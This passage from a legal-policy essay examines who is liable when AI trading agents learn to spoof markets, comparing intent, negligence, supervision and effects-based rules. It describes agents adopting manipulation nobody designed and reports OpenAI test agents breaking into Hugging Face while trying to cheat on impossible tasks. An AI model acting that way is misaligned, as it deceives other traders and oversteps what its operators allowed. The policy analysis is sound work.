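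Those terms can determine whether Robinhood or the customer bears a loss, but they can't establish that the customer intended to manipulate the market. If his agent starts to spoof without his intending it, he has not committed the American offence. He is probably not reckless either, since an ordinary person would not know the research on learned spoofing, and only his broker has a duty to control the orders. In the EU, the effects-based test applies to private individuals as well as firms, so he might face a fine there. This seems harsh, because he probably understands the system less than anyone else involved.

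The model supplier may be better placed than its customers to prevent manipulation. If a thousand customers use agents built on one model that tends to spoof when asked for profit, the supplier can correct the model once, while each customer would have to discover the problem separately. Manipulation law gives the supplier little reason to correct it unless it knows about the spoofing. According to Scopino, the CFTC asked in 2013 whether software firms that provide trading algorithms should have to register, which could have subjected them to a duty of supervision.

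LexBlog expects the developer, the platform and the user to dispute who is responsible. It compares this to the litigation over whether crypto developers are liable for what people do with their software, which went on for years without producing a definitive answer. US congressmen Bill Foster and Brad Sherman have asked the SEC who is legally responsible when AI agents make manipulative trades, according to *US Lawmakers Push SEC for Answers*.

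### Brokers, licences and fees

Rauterberg expects AI to trade at a scale and speed that make case-by-case enforcement impracticable, and recommends rules that shape behaviour in advance. This is easier in trading than on social media, because exchanges and brokers already stand between a trader and the market. They could refuse a program that had not passed a test for known forms of manipulation, or block orders that fit one of those forms. This would protect other traders before they lost money, without anyone having to determine intent.

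Brokers do not always stop manipulation. Lek Securities, for example, loosened a control that was costing it a profitable customer's business. A customer can also spread a scheme over several brokers or exchanges so that none of them sees both the false orders and the real ones.

Licensing could fill some gaps in the supervision rules. Scopino suggests that the CFTC create new categories of registration for traders who use automated systems and make those traders liable for negligent manipulation. The rules would then cover a firm that had stayed outside them because it traded only its own money. But for an individual with one agent and a few thousand dollars, registration might cost more than the account could earn.

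Exchanges could also make spoofing unprofitable by charging for cancelled orders. In the example at the start, the spoofer cancels two false orders of 20,000 shares to make $20, so a fee of a twentieth of a cent per cancelled share would equal her whole profit. But the honest market maker in the same example cancels about 100 orders of 1,000 shares for each order that trades. It would pay $50 in fees for every $20 it earned, and would have to widen its spread from four cents to ten to break even, which would raise costs for every investor who traded with it. A fee limited to large orders that their owner cancels within a second would spare most market makers, but a program could learn to leave its false orders in place for longer, as Sarao did.

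### Congress or the enforcers

Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, thinks it would be a mistake for American enforcers to work out the answers case by case. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) presents the first of his five articles on the strain that AI agents place on American securities law. According to the firm, he argues in the second that liability depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why", and that agents which plan and act for long periods without direction conflict with this. In the last, published in July, the firm says he calls on Congress to act promptly rather than rely on the "trial-and-error enforcement" that the United States tried with crypto.

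The supervision cases support his argument, because none includes a judgment that a firm could use this year to decide how much testing of its program is enough. The first court to decide the question may also do so in a case with an unusual defendant, and other firms would then have to rely on that ruling.

In September, Hall (2026) wrote that over the summer he had treated two situations as hypothetical: a system that develops a manipulative strategy no human designed, and systems that coordinate without any agreement between their deployers. He returned to the subject after a real incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The CyberWire, researchers at the evaluation group METR found that the agents had received impossible tasks in a test of hacking ability and had looked for ways to cheat.

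The break-in is good evidence that agents can adopt serious tactics nobody asked for outside a simulated market. It is weaker evidence for Hall's claim that responsible people will be hard to find, because nobody doubted that OpenAI ran the agents. The open question was what its staff should have foreseen, and negligence law already deals with such questions. Hall's claim is more plausible for market manipulation, because a cancelled order may be innocent or criminal depending on the reason for it, whereas a company can recognise a break-in without knowing why it happened.

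Congress could start from the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. Rauterberg explains that, under one provision, anyone who deployed an AI system would be liable for its violations of securities law without proof of scienter, unless they "took reasonable steps" to prevent them. In effect, this is a negligence standard. The exception matters most for evidence, because the firm, which has the test results and logs, would presumably have to show that it took those steps.

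That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the bill. The provision would amend only the securities laws, so it would not change the outcome for the firm's futures trading in Chicago. These problems weaken the case for relying on legislators. They can set one rule for everybody, but they are slow, and a bill they write before seeing an actual case may cover the wrong markets or people.

### Criminal punishment without fault

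Peterson and Nolette describe a trading start-up that trains an AI agent to maximise returns and programs it to obey federal securities laws. By mistake, the agent's material includes a version of the US Code from before 2010, when Congress banned spoofing. The agent therefore treats spoofing as legal and does it on a large scale. (The ban covers futures, so the start-up would have to trade those as well as shares.) Someone at the start-up may have been negligent, but nobody knowingly or willfully spoofed.

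They conclude that criminal charges would probably fail in such a case. American courts have held that due process generally forbids imprisoning a person without some personal blameworthiness, and that holding a position of responsibility is not enough. The underlying reason, according to a Just Security guide to AI and criminal liability, is that societies usually reserve criminal punishment for deliberate conduct because it is so severe. This argument is persuasive for the period before the alert, but it does not protect the head of trading afterwards, because she knew what the program was doing.

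Peterson and Nolette think the rest should still be punished. They expect prosecutors to turn to civil cases, where some statutes double or triple the damages, and they list ways legislators could go further. One is to extend the responsible corporate officer doctrine to AI agents. Under that doctrine, a senior manager can be guilty of a misdemeanour under American food and drug law without having known of the violation. Extending it would give managers a strong reason to ask what their programs were doing, but it would also convict some who had asked and received a wrong answer.

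Punishing the decision to launch might fit better. Gervais and Nay discuss culpability for reckless deployment, and also endangerment offences, which punish people for creating a danger even if no harm follows, much as dangerous driving is a crime when nobody is hurt. If the head of trading had launched a program that she knew nobody had tested for manipulation, she would be at fault for something she had done. But it is difficult to define adequate testing precisely enough that people know in advance whether they are committing a crime. Even RTS 6 leaves out testing in a market that reacts, which is the test most likely to reveal learned spoofing.

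### What a firm would do under each rule

The rules also differ in what they would lead a profit-seeking firm to do before anything goes wrong.

| Rule | Cheapest way for the firm to stay safe | Who escapes or pays unfairly |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Ask only for profit and avoid learning more | Firms that do not look |
| Recklessness | Check for well-known dangers | Firms that ignore less obvious ones |
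| Supervision or negligence | Run the tests a regulator would expect | Firms whose program finds a tactic the tests miss |
| Reasonable steps as a defence | The same, and keep proof | The same, if they have the records |
| Effects | Look as hard as it pays to, or use fixed rules | Careful firms, which pay anyway |

An intent test rewards a firm for not monitoring its trading program. Suppose the program trades 250 days a year and earns $2.5 million if nobody watches it. If the firm spends $200,000 on monitoring and retrains the program to trade honestly, the program earns $625,000 and the firm keeps $425,000. Under a pure intent test, the firm therefore makes about $2.1 million a year more by not monitoring, and it risks liability only if it discovers the manipulation and lets it continue.

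Under American law, ignorance is not always a defense. Recklessness includes refusing to investigate something doubtful, and courts treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately took steps to avoid confirming it. But both doctrines require some warning sign, and a firm can arrange to receive few of them. It could set its surveillance thresholds high, delete training logs, or give the head of trading a report that shows only profits.

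An intent test also gives deliberate manipulators a way to hide their intent. Someone with Coscia's aims would no longer have to describe a decoy to a programmer. He could buy a learning program, let it place and cancel large orders, train it where other traders react to its orders, and reward it for profit. His instructions would look the same as an honest firm's. If he trained several programs and used only those that spoofed, investigators might catch him by examining the versions he rejected, but only if he had saved them.

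Ropes & Gray lawyers advise firms to document the user's intent clearly and to audit their algorithms regularly. Any firm, honest or not, can easily write a memo that states a lawful aim, so regulators should give such memos little weight. Audits are more useful, but if a firm ignores what an audit finds, prosecutors can later use its knowledge of the problem to convict it. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend an audit only to a client prepared to act on the result.

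A supervision rule makes failing to monitor an offence in itself, but it deters firms only if the penalty is large enough. If a regulator catches one in five firms that don't monitor and takes back the extra $1.875 million, the fine would have to be about $8.5 million to make monitoring more profitable than not monitoring. If it catches one in two, a fine of about $2.3 million would be enough. Rauterberg describes a general preference among scholars for lighter sanctions and lighter burdens of proof. With lighter sanctions, regulators would have to catch a larger share of offenders.

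An effects-based test also removes the advantage of ignorance, because the firm is liable whether or not it knows about the manipulation. An alert then helps the firm by letting it stop sooner. Since the firm is liable even for manipulation that careful testing misses, it also has reason to consider whether to use a learning program at all. If learning programs make trading cheaper, avoiding them would be a loss for traders.

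Under any rule, a firm would keep some of the advantage of ignorance as long as its own records are the best evidence against it. Regulators could reduce this advantage by promising no further penalty for the period before an alert if the firm stops its program soon after the alert, reports the orders and returns the profits. The head of trading in the scenario would then have lost about $150,000 by acting on the alert, and would have had a reason to want the alert earlier.
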